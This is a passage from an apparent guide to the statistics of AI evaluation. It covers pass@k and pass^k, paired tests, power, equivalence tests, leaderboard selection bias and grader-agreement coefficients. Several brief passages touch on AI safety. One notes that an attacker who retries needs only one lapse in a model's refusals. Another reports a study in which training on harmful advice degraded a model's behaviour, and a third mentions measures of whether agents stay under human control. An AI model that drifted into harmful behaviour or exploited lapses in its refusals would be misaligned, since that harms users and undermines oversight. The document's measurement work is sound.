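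Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, relax the second assumption by fitting a larger statistical model to 22 agent benchmarks. It adds terms for the scaffold and for combinations, such as an AI model doing unusually well on one task or with one scaffold. Few teams had repeated the same task with the same model and scaffold, so the analysis could not separate run noise from effects specific to that combination. It did show that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097, on a scale where 1 means a perfectly reliable ranking of the underlying models, because most of the benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds. Testing the same models with more scaffolds would help more.

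## Should success mean one pass in k tries, or k passes?

Averaging repeated runs estimates the chance that a single attempt succeeds. But some users can make many attempts and keep the best, while others need every attempt to work. Let p be the probability that a system passes a given item on one run. If the runs are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ and all k pass with probability pᵏ. Averaging over the items gives two measures:

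pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the chance that at least one of k runs passes

pass^k = average of pᵏ, the chance that all k runs pass

Both equal the ordinary pass rate when k is 1. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

Pass@k suits a search whose results someone can check. A programmer with a good set of tests can generate 100 versions of a function and keep one that passes. Pass^k suits a service that must work every time, such as an agent that handles refunds, because customers with the same request should all get the same correct treatment. It also suits safety tests in which a pass is a refusal, because an attacker who can retry needs only one failure. A model that refuses a harmful request 99% of the time will refuse it 100 times in a row only 37% of the time.

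Chen, Tworek and colleagues made pass@k well known in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced HumanEval and Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. They credited the measure to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues and found a better way to estimate it. Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced pass^k three years later in *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents. The agent talks to a customer simulated by a second language model, follows a company's rules and changes records in a database. It passes if the database ends up in the right state and the customer has received the necessary information. The best model at the time, GPT-4o, passed about 61% of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents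 to use tools, still reports pass^k for τ-bench.

### Estimating both measures from the same runs

The simplest way to estimate pass@5 is to run each item five times and take the share of items with at least one pass. This estimate is unbiased but noisy, because each item contributes only a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues instead ran each problem n = 200 times and used all the runs to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

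Suppose c of an item's n runs pass. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the runs, and C(n − c, k) of these choices contain only fails. The share of choices with at least one pass is therefore

Estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Similarly, C(c, k) of the choices contain only passes, so

Estimate of pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, k) is zero when a is smaller than k. To get the score for the whole test, average the estimates over the items.

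Both estimates are unbiased. Any k of the n runs are k independent attempts, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ and all pass with probability pᵏ. Averaging over every choice of k runs reduces the noise without changing the expected value.

For an item with n = 10, c = 3 and k = 5, 21 of the 252 ways to choose five runs contain only fails, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 = 0.917. Putting the observed pass rate of 0.3 into the definition gives a lower *plug-in* estimate of 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.832. The plug-in estimate corresponds to drawing five runs from the ten with replacement, so the same failed run can be counted several times. Without replacement, each fail drawn leaves fewer fails to draw, and the chance of five fails in a row is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6 = 0.083 instead of 0.168.

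This example alone doesn't show which estimate is closer to the truth. If p really is 0.3, the true pass@5 is 0.832 and the plug-in is exactly right here. But over many repetitions of ten runs, the plug-in averages only 0.760, while the other estimate averages 0.832. The curve 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ flattens as p rises, so an unlucky set of runs lowers the plug-in by more than an equally lucky set raises it. For pass^k the curve bends the other way, so the plug-in is too high on average. An item with eight passes in ten has an estimated pass^5 of 56/252, or 0.222, but a plug-in value of 0.328.

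Chen and colleagues found that the plug-in estimate of pass@k is still biased even when n is more than five times k. The bias shrinks as n grows, so a model can appear to improve just because its team took more samples.

Even the unbiased estimates are unstable when k is close to n. An item that passes once in n runs has an estimated pass@k of k/n, compared with zero if it never passes. With ten runs, one lucky pass raises the estimate from 0 to 0.5 for pass@5 and from 0 to 1 for pass@10. For an item with p = 0.05, the true pass@10 is 0.40, and the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.49 with ten runs and about 0.14 with 100. These errors partly cancel out over a large test, but not over one with 15 or 30 items.

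### Systems with the same average

An average pass rate determines neither measure when k is above 1. Here are three imaginary systems that all average 50%:

| How the system does on the items | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes every item with probability 0.5 | 94% | 6% |
| Pass probabilities evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Always passes half the items, never passes the rest | 50% | 50% |

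Retrying helps with the first system but not with the last. If no one can check the outputs, the last system is easier to work with because users can learn which tasks not to give it. For a system with average pass rate r, pass^k lies between rᵏ and r, and pass@k lies between r and 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ. The exact values depend on how much p varies between items, which also separates item variation from run variation in the standard error.

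If GPT-4o had passed every τ-bench retail task with the same probability of 61%, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. Its actual pass^8 of nearly 25% means that it handled a fair number of the tasks very consistently and did badly on others. But pass^8 describes eight attempts at the same task. If a customer instead makes eight unrelated requests, drawn at random from such tasks, the chance that all eight succeed is about 2%. A company should therefore use pass^k for a request that recurs, and the average pass rate raised to the power of the number of requests for a long series of different ones.

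### When nobody can tell which attempt succeeded

Pass@k counts an item as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct, but the user benefits only if someone can identify a correct one. Random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test has an expected pass rate of 25% and a pass@10 of 94%, yet the ten guesses tell the user nothing about which option is correct.

Chen and colleagues measured the difference with Codex-S, a version of Codex further trained on correct functions. It solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, 77.5% had at least one correct solution, which is the score for a user who can choose among the attempts by running the benchmark's tests. They also tried choosing without the tests, by taking the attempt to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token. This solved 44.5% of the problems, a gain of 6.8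 points over one attempt, compared with 39.8 points when the tests guided the choice.

Newer selection methods may do better, but the evaluator still has to test the whole procedure. If a product generates 100 answers and shows the user one, its pass rate is the share of *shown* answers that are correct. Imperfect tests also become a bigger problem as k grows. If each faulty program has a 2% chance of passing the tests, the chance that at least one of 100 passes is 87%.

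The best settings for pass@k can also differ from those for a single attempt. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a higher temperature makes the attempts more varied and so more likely to include a success. If a developer reports each score at its own best temperature, users can't get both scores with a single setting.

### A Bayesian alternative

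Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Pass@k* that evaluators should stop using pass@k to rank models, because it is noisy when k is close to the number of runs and has no simple formula for its uncertainty. The second objection is too strong for claims about new items. The unbiased estimator gives one number per item, so on a large test evaluators can calculate a standard error from those numbers just as they do from item averages.

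The method starts with a uniform prior on each item's pass probability. After c passes in N runs, the estimate for the item is (c + 1)/(N + 2), and the score is the average over items. The score and its standard deviation both have exact formulas. The method also extends to more than two outcomes, such as correct, partly correct and refused, with a weight for each. The prior is then a Dirichlet distribution, the many-category version of the Beta distribution.

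To test it, they ran models 80 times on each question from four sets of math contest problems and counted how many runs it took for the ranking of 11 models to stop changing. On the 2025 HMMT contest, the Bayesian ranking settled after 44.2 runs on average, compared with about 69.5 for the best version of pass@k. On another 2025 contest, BrUMO, the figures were 27.1 and 48.5. On the 2025 AIME, neither ranking reliably settled within 80 runs.

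However, the final ranking was by average accuracy over all 80 runs, and Hariri and colleagues prove that their score with a uniform prior always ranks models as average accuracy does. So the experiment shows that average accuracy from a few runs predicts average accuracy from many runs better than pass@k does. That is a good reason not to substitute pass@k for accuracy, but it doesn't show that pass@k is a poor way to choose a model for a search. Accuracy can't distinguish the three systems in the table above.

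The Bayesian score can also be a biased estimate of the pass rate. Suppose a system always passes 90 of 100 items and never passes the other 10, and each item is run four times. The score is 76.7%, with a 95% interval of about 74% to 79%, although the system's benchmark accuracy is 90%. Bowyer and colleagues applied their uniform prior once, to the overall pass rate, but here each item has its own prior, which pulls its estimated pass rate towards 50%. Running each item more times reduces this pull, but adding items does not. Hariri and colleagues note that their score and standard deviation can be converted to the scale of average accuracy. Here that gives 90%, plus or minus about 4 points, which is a sensible interval for this fixed set of items.

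### The Princeton study of agent reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested whether more accurate agents are also more dependable. They borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to define twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources.
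- Robustness is how well accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or users reword their requests.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (March 2026) described results from over 500 benchmark runs of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It urged NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement of an evaluation instead of an optional setting that trades cost against uncertainty. The later conference version of the study covers 15 models and acknowledges a mistake that readers found in an earlier preprint's outcome-consistency calculation, so the later version is the one to use.

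The team ran each model five times on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability (the average of consistency, robustness and predictability) improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rates, improved noticeably. Outcome consistency stayed low for all models, with a clear gap between pass@k and pass^k.

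If a share r of a task's runs pass, its outcome consistency is

(2r − 1)²

This equals 1 if all five runs have the same result, 0.36 if they split four to one and 0.04 if they split three to two. The formula is biased in the same way as the plug-in estimate of pass^k. A system that passes every task with probability 0.5 should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average. The team also set the temperature to 0 where it could, and acknowledges that this may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The formula and the temperature setting probably both raise the scores, so the finding that consistency is low seems fairly safe.

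Comparisons between models are harder to interpret. An agent that fails every task has a perfect outcome consistency of 1, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy. Ignoring small-sample bias, an agent that passes every task 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that passes every task half the time scores 0. A model can therefore become less consistent by this measure as it improves from passing almost nothing to passing half its tasks. This may partly explain their finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more from run to run. Comparing models with similar accuracy would help separate the two explanations.

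The 26 airline tasks are also a small sample for ranking models. If outcome consistency has a standard deviation of 0.4 between tasks, the standard error of its mean is about 0.08. The study used only one scaffold per benchmark, and the team notes that other scaffolds could give quite different results. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adopts the four groups and adds two for agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory. These cover whether the agents can recover from failures and whether people can keep them under control.

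## When is one model better than another?

Suppose a team runs models A and B once each on the same 500 items:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 350 | 40 | 390 |
| A fails | 25 | 85 | 110 |
| Total | 375 | 125 | 500 |

Model A passes 78% and model B passes 75%. To judge whether luck could explain the 3-point lead, the team divides the lead by its standard error to get z. By convention, a difference is *statistically significant* if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens 5% of the time when two models are equally good. This test is equivalent to checking whether the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, between equally good models, so a z of 1.96 corresponds to a p of 0.05.

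### The same lead under three tests

The *unpaired test* treats the scores as if each model had answered its own separate set of 500 items. The variances of independent scores add up, so

Standard error = √(0.78 × 0.22/500 + 0.75 × 0.25/500) = 2.7 points

This gives z = 1.1 and p = 0.26.

The *paired test* uses the difference between the two marks on each item. The difference is 1 on the 40 items that only A passes, −1 on the 25 that only B passes and 0 on the other 435. Its mean is 0.03 and the mean of its square is 65/500, or 0.13, so its variance is 0.13 − 0.03² = 0.1291. Then

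Standard error = √(0.1291/500) = 1.6 points

and z = 1.9, with p = 0.06.

*McNemar's test* uses only the 65 items on which the models disagree. If the models are equally good, each of these items is as likely to favour A as B, so the number favouring A behaves like the number of heads in 65 fair coin tosses. With b items that only A passes and c that only B passes,

z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = 15/√65 = 1.86

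which also gives a p of about 0.06. Exact coin-toss probabilities, which avoid the normal curve, give about 0.08.

None of the tests gives a result that is significant at the usual threshold, but the paired test and McNemar's test come much closer than the unpaired one. The unpaired test is the right one when the models answered different items, and it is often the only one a reader can run with just the two scores.

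### How pairing reduces the error

The variance of a difference between two quantities is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. If ρ is now the correlation between the two models' marks, then

Paired standard error² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B

When ρ = 0, this is the unpaired formula. When the two models have equal standard errors, pairing multiplies the standard error of the difference by √(1 − ρ). In the example, the covariance is 0.70 − 0.78 × 0.75 = 0.115 and ρ is 0.64, so pairing reduces the standard error by about 40%.

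Pairing results by problem removes the noise from variation in difficulty that the two models share, but reducing the noise between runs requires averaging over repeated runs. On HumanEval, Wang finds that for typical models that solve about half of the problems, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test with one run per problem. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers this to about 8 points, and together they lower it to between 2 and 4.

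In another of Wang's examples, two training runs started from the same saved model, and one scored higher on SWE-bench Verified throughout. A paired comparison with one attempt per task gave a z-score of 1.7. Averaging each task's scores over five consecutive saved versions raised the z-score to 3.5.

Wang also found that, across many tests and pairs of models, the paired standard error of a difference with one run per item is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. The formula gives this result for a correlation of 0.5. Readers can therefore use the ordinary standard error as an estimate when comparing published scores. For models A and B, this estimate is 1.9 points, slightly more than the true 1.6.

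On a test of 2,000 items with pass rates near 80%, the gap between two models must exceed about 2.5 points to be statistically significant in an unpaired test, or 1.8 points in a paired test if the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, notes that a 2-point gap on a few thousand items is often small enough to be due to chance. The library applies decades-old methods directly to the output of common evaluation tools. When items come in clusters, the clustered formula applies to the per-item differences between the models' scores as it does to a single model's scores.

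### Why overlapping intervals do not prove a tie

The difference between two models can be statistically significant even when their 95% intervals overlap. Readers often compare models by checking for overlap, and can miss such a difference. Suppose the 65 disagreements had split 45 to 20 in A's favour. A would have passed 79% of the items (95% interval 75.4% to 82.6%) and B 74% (70.2% to 77.8%). The intervals overlap by more than 2 points, but the paired z is 3.1 and McNemar's p is about 0.002.

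Two intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the scores are 3.9 standard errors apart. The unpaired test requires a gap of 2.8 standard errors, because independent errors partly cancel, and a paired test with a correlation of 0.5 requires 1.96. If the intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant, provided the models' results are not negatively correlated. If they do overlap, the reader needs the interval for the difference. Error bars on individual models can't replace it because, as Wang points out, the difference between two similar models has a much smaller error than the difference between two dissimilar ones.

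### Comparisons on small tests

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated comparisons between models, starting with two models whose results were independent. On small tests, normal-curve intervals for the difference contained the true value far less often than they should have. Fisher's exact test, which compares the two models' odds of passing, guarantees at least the stated coverage, but its intervals were too wide, especially on the smallest tests.

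One recommended method for small tests is Bayesian. The analyst draws 2,000 values from the Beta posterior for each model's pass rate, subtracts model B's values from model A's, and takes the middle 95% of the differences. The same draws give the probability that A is better. If A passes 17 of 20 items and B passes 12 of a different 20, that probability is about 96% under uniform priors.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired results by drawing two correlated values for each item, one per model, and marking a pass whenever a model's value was above zero. All the non-Bayesian methods they tried had poor coverage on small tests. They recommend a paired Bayesian method, which works like their method for clustered items but estimates two pass rates and a correlation, and uses the correlation to narrow the interval. They consider the simpler unpaired Bayesian method a reasonable substitute. As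 in the earlier simulations, the priors matched the simulated models, which favoured the Bayesian methods.

The exact version of McNemar's test also works for paired results, but it needs enough disagreements. If the models disagree on five items and A wins all five, p is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.063. Even with no losses, A needs at least six wins to reach significance, and similar models may never produce that result on a 20-item test.

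### How many items does a comparison need?

Before running an evaluation, a team can calculate whether it will be large enough. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a stated size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true difference that the test detects with that power.

Let V be the variance of the score difference on one item, so the standard error over n items is √(V/n). The difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. When the true difference is δ, observed differences follow a normal curve centred on δ, and 80% of them are higher than δ minus 0.84 standard errors. Power is therefore 80% when that point coincides with the threshold:

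δ − 0.84 × √(V/n) = 1.96 × √(V/n)

Solving for δ and then for n gives

δ = 2.80 × √(V/n)

n = 2.80² × V/δ²

Halving the difference that the team wants to detect quadruples the number of items. Miller divides V into three parts:

V = ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B

Here ω² is the variance across items of the difference between the two models' pass probabilities, and it is small when the same items are hard for both. σ_A² is the average run-to-run variance of A's marks and K_A is the number of times A is run on each item. σ_B² and K_B are defined the same way for B. More runs per item reduce the last two terms but not ω².

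In Miller's first example, ω² is 1/9 and there is no run noise. Detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power then takes 969 items, and Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. The second example has 198 items and run variances of 1/6. Miller reports that increasing the runs per item from 1 to 10 lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points, though the formula gives 13.3 and 7.6.

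Both examples contain a small error. Miller assumes that each model's pass probabilities have a variance of 1/12 and a correlation of 0.5, which makes ω² equal to 1/12, not 1/9. With the corrected value, the first example needs 727 items, and the minimum detectable effect in the second falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points. The first example's assumption of no run noise matters more. With run variances of 1/6 and one run per item, Miller's V would be four times as large, and the team would need almost 3,900 items.

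For models A and B above, V is 0.1291, so 500 items give a minimum detectable effect of 4.5 points. If A's true lead is 3 points, the measured difference will be significant only about 46% of the time. The team would need about 1,130 items to raise that power to 80%.

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. On the 500-item test, an observed lead must be at least about 3.1 points to be significant. If A's true lead is 3 points, every significant result in A's favour therefore exaggerates it, and the average lead across those results would be about 4.4 points.

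### Showing that two models are about equally good

A difference that isn't significant doesn't show that two models are equal, though reports often describe it as "no difference". The paired 95% interval for A's lead runs from −0.1 to 6.1 points, so the results are compatible with equal models and with a 6-point lead. A small enough test would almost never find a significant difference, even between models of very different quality.

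An *equivalence test* assumes that the models differ by at least some margin and requires evidence against that assumption. The team chooses the margin before seeing the results, based on how large a difference would matter to users. With a margin of 2 points, it runs two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. One tests whether A leads by at least 2 points, and the other tests whether B does. If the team can reject both possibilities, it can claim that the models are equivalent within 2 points. It can get the same answer by checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −2 and 2. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test leaves out 5% at one end.

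A *non-inferiority test* uses only one of the two. If B is much cheaper than A, the team may only need to show that B isn't more than 5 points worse. The 90% interval for A's lead is 0.4 to 5.6 points, so the team can't show this. It could with a margin of 6 points, so the team should choose the margin before seeing the interval.

Showing that two models are equivalent can take more data than finding a difference between them. If two models are equally good but disagree on 13% of the items, the same rate as A and B, it takes about 2,800 items to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points. Showing non-inferiority with the same margin takes about 2,000.

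*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a method for detecting changes in a model's behaviour after further training. The method first compares two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how much results differ by chance. It then uses equivalence bounds fixed in advance, so that a result of "no change" includes a limit on how large an undetected change could be. Each question appears in six wordings, which the analysis treats as one cluster.

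A finding that two models are equivalent applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan, for example, trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before answering, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when 75% of the training advice was harmful. Its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose when reasoning was off.

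### Comparing many models

When a team runs a test with a 5% false-positive rate on many pairs of models, the chance of at least one false positive can be much higher than 5%. With four equally good models, there are six pairs to test, and if the tests were independent, that chance would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. Real tests are not independent, because several pairs share a model. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equal models on 400 shared questions and found at least one false positive in 19% of 2,000 repetitions.

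The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With six tests, the difference between two models is significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/6, or about 0.0083. This lowered the false-positive rate in the simulation to 4%. *Holm's method* gives the same guarantee but can detect more differences. It compares the smallest of the six p-values with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

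Mandujano Reyes then compared six small open models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. The best scored 29.1% and the worst 23.8%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly without a correction, and three did with either Bonferroni or Holm. One of those three narrowly missed significance when Mandujano Reyes used a mixed model instead of paired tests (p = 0.0034, against a threshold of 0.0033). A ranking that depends on such a small difference is uncertain with either method. The two pairs that lost significance after correction may still differ, since a stricter threshold also reduces power.

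Mandujano Reyes recommends a single overall test of whether all the models are equal before comparing them in pairs. On the MMLU-Pro results, this test gave a p-value of 0.0005 when the analysis accounted for which question each mark came from, and 0.013 when it did not. The pairwise comparisons still need a correction for multiple comparisons, which must also count any that the team ran but did not report.

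### The best of many scores

Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints, versions of a model saved at different stages of training, each with a true pass rate of 80%. The developer tests each one on a separate set of 500 items and publishes the best score. Each score has a standard error of 1.8 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal curve averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score will be about 3.3 points too high on average. The usual 95% interval around it will miss the true rate about 40% of the time.

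If all 20 checkpoints answer the same 500 items, the differences between them are less noisy. With a correlation of 0.64 between their marks, the expected gain from choosing the best falls to 2.0 points. Repeated runs would reduce that gain further.

When the checkpoints' true pass rates differ, part of the winner's lead is real. If those true rates have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, the same as the standard error, the best of 20 independently tested checkpoints will score about 4.7 points above the average checkpoint, and about half of that lead will be due to luck.

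The developer can get an unbiased score by retesting the chosen checkpoint on fresh items. Kaplan did something similar when choosing what to measure. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, two showed the clearest shifts. Kaplan then wrote new questions for those two and reported only the results from the new questions.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined selection on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes. A user sends a prompt to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that

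Probability that i beats j = πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ)

Arena scores are on a logarithmic scale of strength, where a lead of 50 points corresponds to winning about 57% of the votes.

The researchers, several of whom worked at Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard, found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model before releasing one. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same months. They found none from academic labs. A developer could publish only the highest score, which would then be the highest of several noisy estimates.

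To estimate how much this could matter, the researchers simulated private versions with an average score of 1200. The main text reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, while a summary in the same paper reports about 100 points from testing 10. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the real site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

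LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed the size of the effect and the charge of unfair access. It said the site's rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test several versions, as far as capacity allowed. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve with an arbitrary spread, which determined the result. It also argues that the simulation did not separate luck from real differences between versions, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best version. In LMArena's own simulation of identical models, the best of 50 gained only about 11 points after 3,000 votes.

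The operators are right that luck alone can't explain the 50-point figure, but the bias can be larger than their estimate of 11 points. The intervals around the two identical copies imply a standard error of about 11 points each, so the best of 20 such copies would score about 20 points too high. The operators' estimate is consistent with this because their simulation used 3,000 votes per model. With the site's minimum of 1,000 votes, errors would be √3 times as large, which would raise their estimate from 11 points to 19. That is less than half the gain in the disputed simulation, but more than the 17 points that separated the two identical copies.

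The operators also replied that the two copies had overlapping intervals, so the difference between them was ordinary noise. They are right, since the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors, but this doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes the best of many scores benefits from that noise. They further argued that the bias disappears as users keep voting on the released model. It does shrink, but if the earlier votes still count, an equal number of new votes only halves it.

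In an earlier reply, the operators stressed that they publish only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison objected that this does not address the main problem, because a developer can use the private scores to choose which model to release.

Even a real improvement on Chatbot Arena may not carry over to other uses. In April 2025, the operators said in a statement quoted by Willison that the version of Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the publicly released version. The Cohere researchers trained a model on mixes with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site, while its score on MMLU fell slightly. The operators pointed out that a language model judged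 the ArenaHard answers, so the result does not measure a gain in human votes.

The site has since changed its labels but still allows private testing. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets developers test several versions before a release and receive the results privately. The site marks a released model's score as preliminary until it has collected enough fresh votes. Readers can see from the label that a score may be too high, but to estimate by how much, they would need to know how many versions the developer tested.

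## How much do graders agree beyond chance?

The earlier comparisons between models assumed the grader's marks were correct. To check a grader, a team usually asks people to label some of the same outputs and counts how often the labels match. But the labels can match often even if the grader can't detect failures. If 95% of outputs are good, a grader that passes everything agrees with a careful human reviewer 95% of the time.

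### Observed agreement, chance agreement and kappa

*Observed agreement*, pₒ, is the share of outputs to which two graders give the same label. *Chance agreement*, pₑ, is the agreement expected if they labelled independently, each at their own rates. If humans pass a share h of the outputs and the judge passes a share j, then

pₑ = h × j + (1 − h) × (1 − j)

For the judge that passes everything, j is 1 and h is 0.95, so chance agreement is also 95%. Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, proposed measuring agreement above chance as a share of the most that was possible above chance:

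κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

This is *Cohen's kappa*. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance. The judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0.

Suppose a better judge and a human reviewer label the same 200 outputs:

| | Human passes | Human fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Judge fails | 10 | 90 | 100 |
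| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Observed agreement is 180/200, or 0.90. Each grader passes half the outputs, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. A simple standard error treats chance agreement as known:

Standard error of κ = √(pₒ(1 − pₒ)/n) / (1 − pₑ)

The standard error of kappa here is 0.0212/0.50 = 0.042, which gives a 95% interval of 0.72 to 0.88. A fuller formula that allows for the uncertainty in pₑ gives the same answer for this evenly balanced table. With only 50 outputs at the same rates, the interval would be 0.63 to 0.97.

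Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, prefer a bootstrap interval. They advise resampling whole outputs if the judge marks several criteria on each one, because the marks on a single output form a cluster. As with a perfect pass rate, the bootstrap interval has zero width if the judge matches the human on every output.

### Scott's pi, weighted kappa, Fleiss' kappa and alpha

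*Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) reviews many variants of kappa. Four of them appear often in AI evaluations.

*Scott's pi*, which is older than kappa, calculates chance agreement differently. It assumes that both graders pass outputs at the same rate, the average of their two rates. The difference matters when one grader is much more lenient. Suppose humans pass 100 of 200 outputs and a judge passes 160. They agree on 95 passes and 35 fails, so observed agreement is 0.65. Cohen's chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50, which gives a kappa of 0.30. For pi, the common pass rate is 65%, so chance agreement is 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545 and pi is 0.23.

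*Weighted kappa*, from Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, is for disagreements that differ in seriousness. The analyst gives each kind of disagreement a weight, often the squared distance between the two grades, and calculates

κ_w = 1 − (average weight observed) / (average weight expected by chance)

Suppose humans and two judges grade 90 answers as wrong, partly right or right, and everyone uses each grade 30 times. Each judge differs from the humans on 24 answers, so both have an ordinary kappa of 0.60. Judge A's disagreements are all one grade apart, while judge B's are all between wrong and right. If each disagreement is weighted by the squared distance between the grades, the average weight expected by chance is 1.33. The observed average is 0.27 for A and 1.07 for B, so weighted kappa is 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B. With unsquared distances, the values are 0.70 and 0.40, so a report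 should state which weights it used.

*Fleiss' kappa* extends chance-corrected agreement to more than two graders. *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters* (Fleiss, 1971) requires the same number of graders for every item but allows different people to grade different items, which suits crowdsourced labels. Observed agreement is the share of grader pairs that agree on each item, averaged over the items. If three people label an output and split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees. Chance agreement is based on how often all the graders combined used each label, so with two graders Fleiss' kappa equals Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa.

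*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. The analyst chooses how to measure the distance between two labels, so alpha works for unordered categories, ordered grades and numerical scores. It also allows any number of graders and missing labels, as Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, explains. If some reviewers skipped some outputs, alpha can still use the labels they gave. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, proposed it as the standard measure, because researchers had so many coefficients to choose from that they were easily confused.

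For pass/fail labels with none missing, it hardly matters whether you use Fleiss' kappa or alpha. Rao and Callison-Burch show that the two differ only by a small-sample correction. For the lenient judge, both round to 0.23.

### Why correlation is not agreement

Many evaluators report the correlation between a judge's scores and human scores, which measures how closely the two rise and fall together along a straight line. If humans grade four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a harsh judge grades them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1, although they agree on none of the grades. The judge could still rank systems correctly, but a rule such as "release if the average is at least 4" could reject a system that would pass on human grades.

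Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested 54 judges at NVIDIA with both kinds of measure. The judges compared 1,994 answers with reference answers, and three people graded each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1. In the first stage, 36 judges passed by reaching a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human grade. The second stage compared each judge's average kappa with the humans to the humans' average kappa with one another, which was 0.801. A judge failed if it was more than one standard deviation below the human average, and 27 of the 36 passed. That standard deviation was calculated from only three kappas, one for each pair of human graders, so judges near the cut-off could easily have fallen on the other side of it.

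With pass/fail labels, correlation and kappa are much closer. Let C be the share of outputs that both graders pass, minus h × j, the share expected by chance. Then

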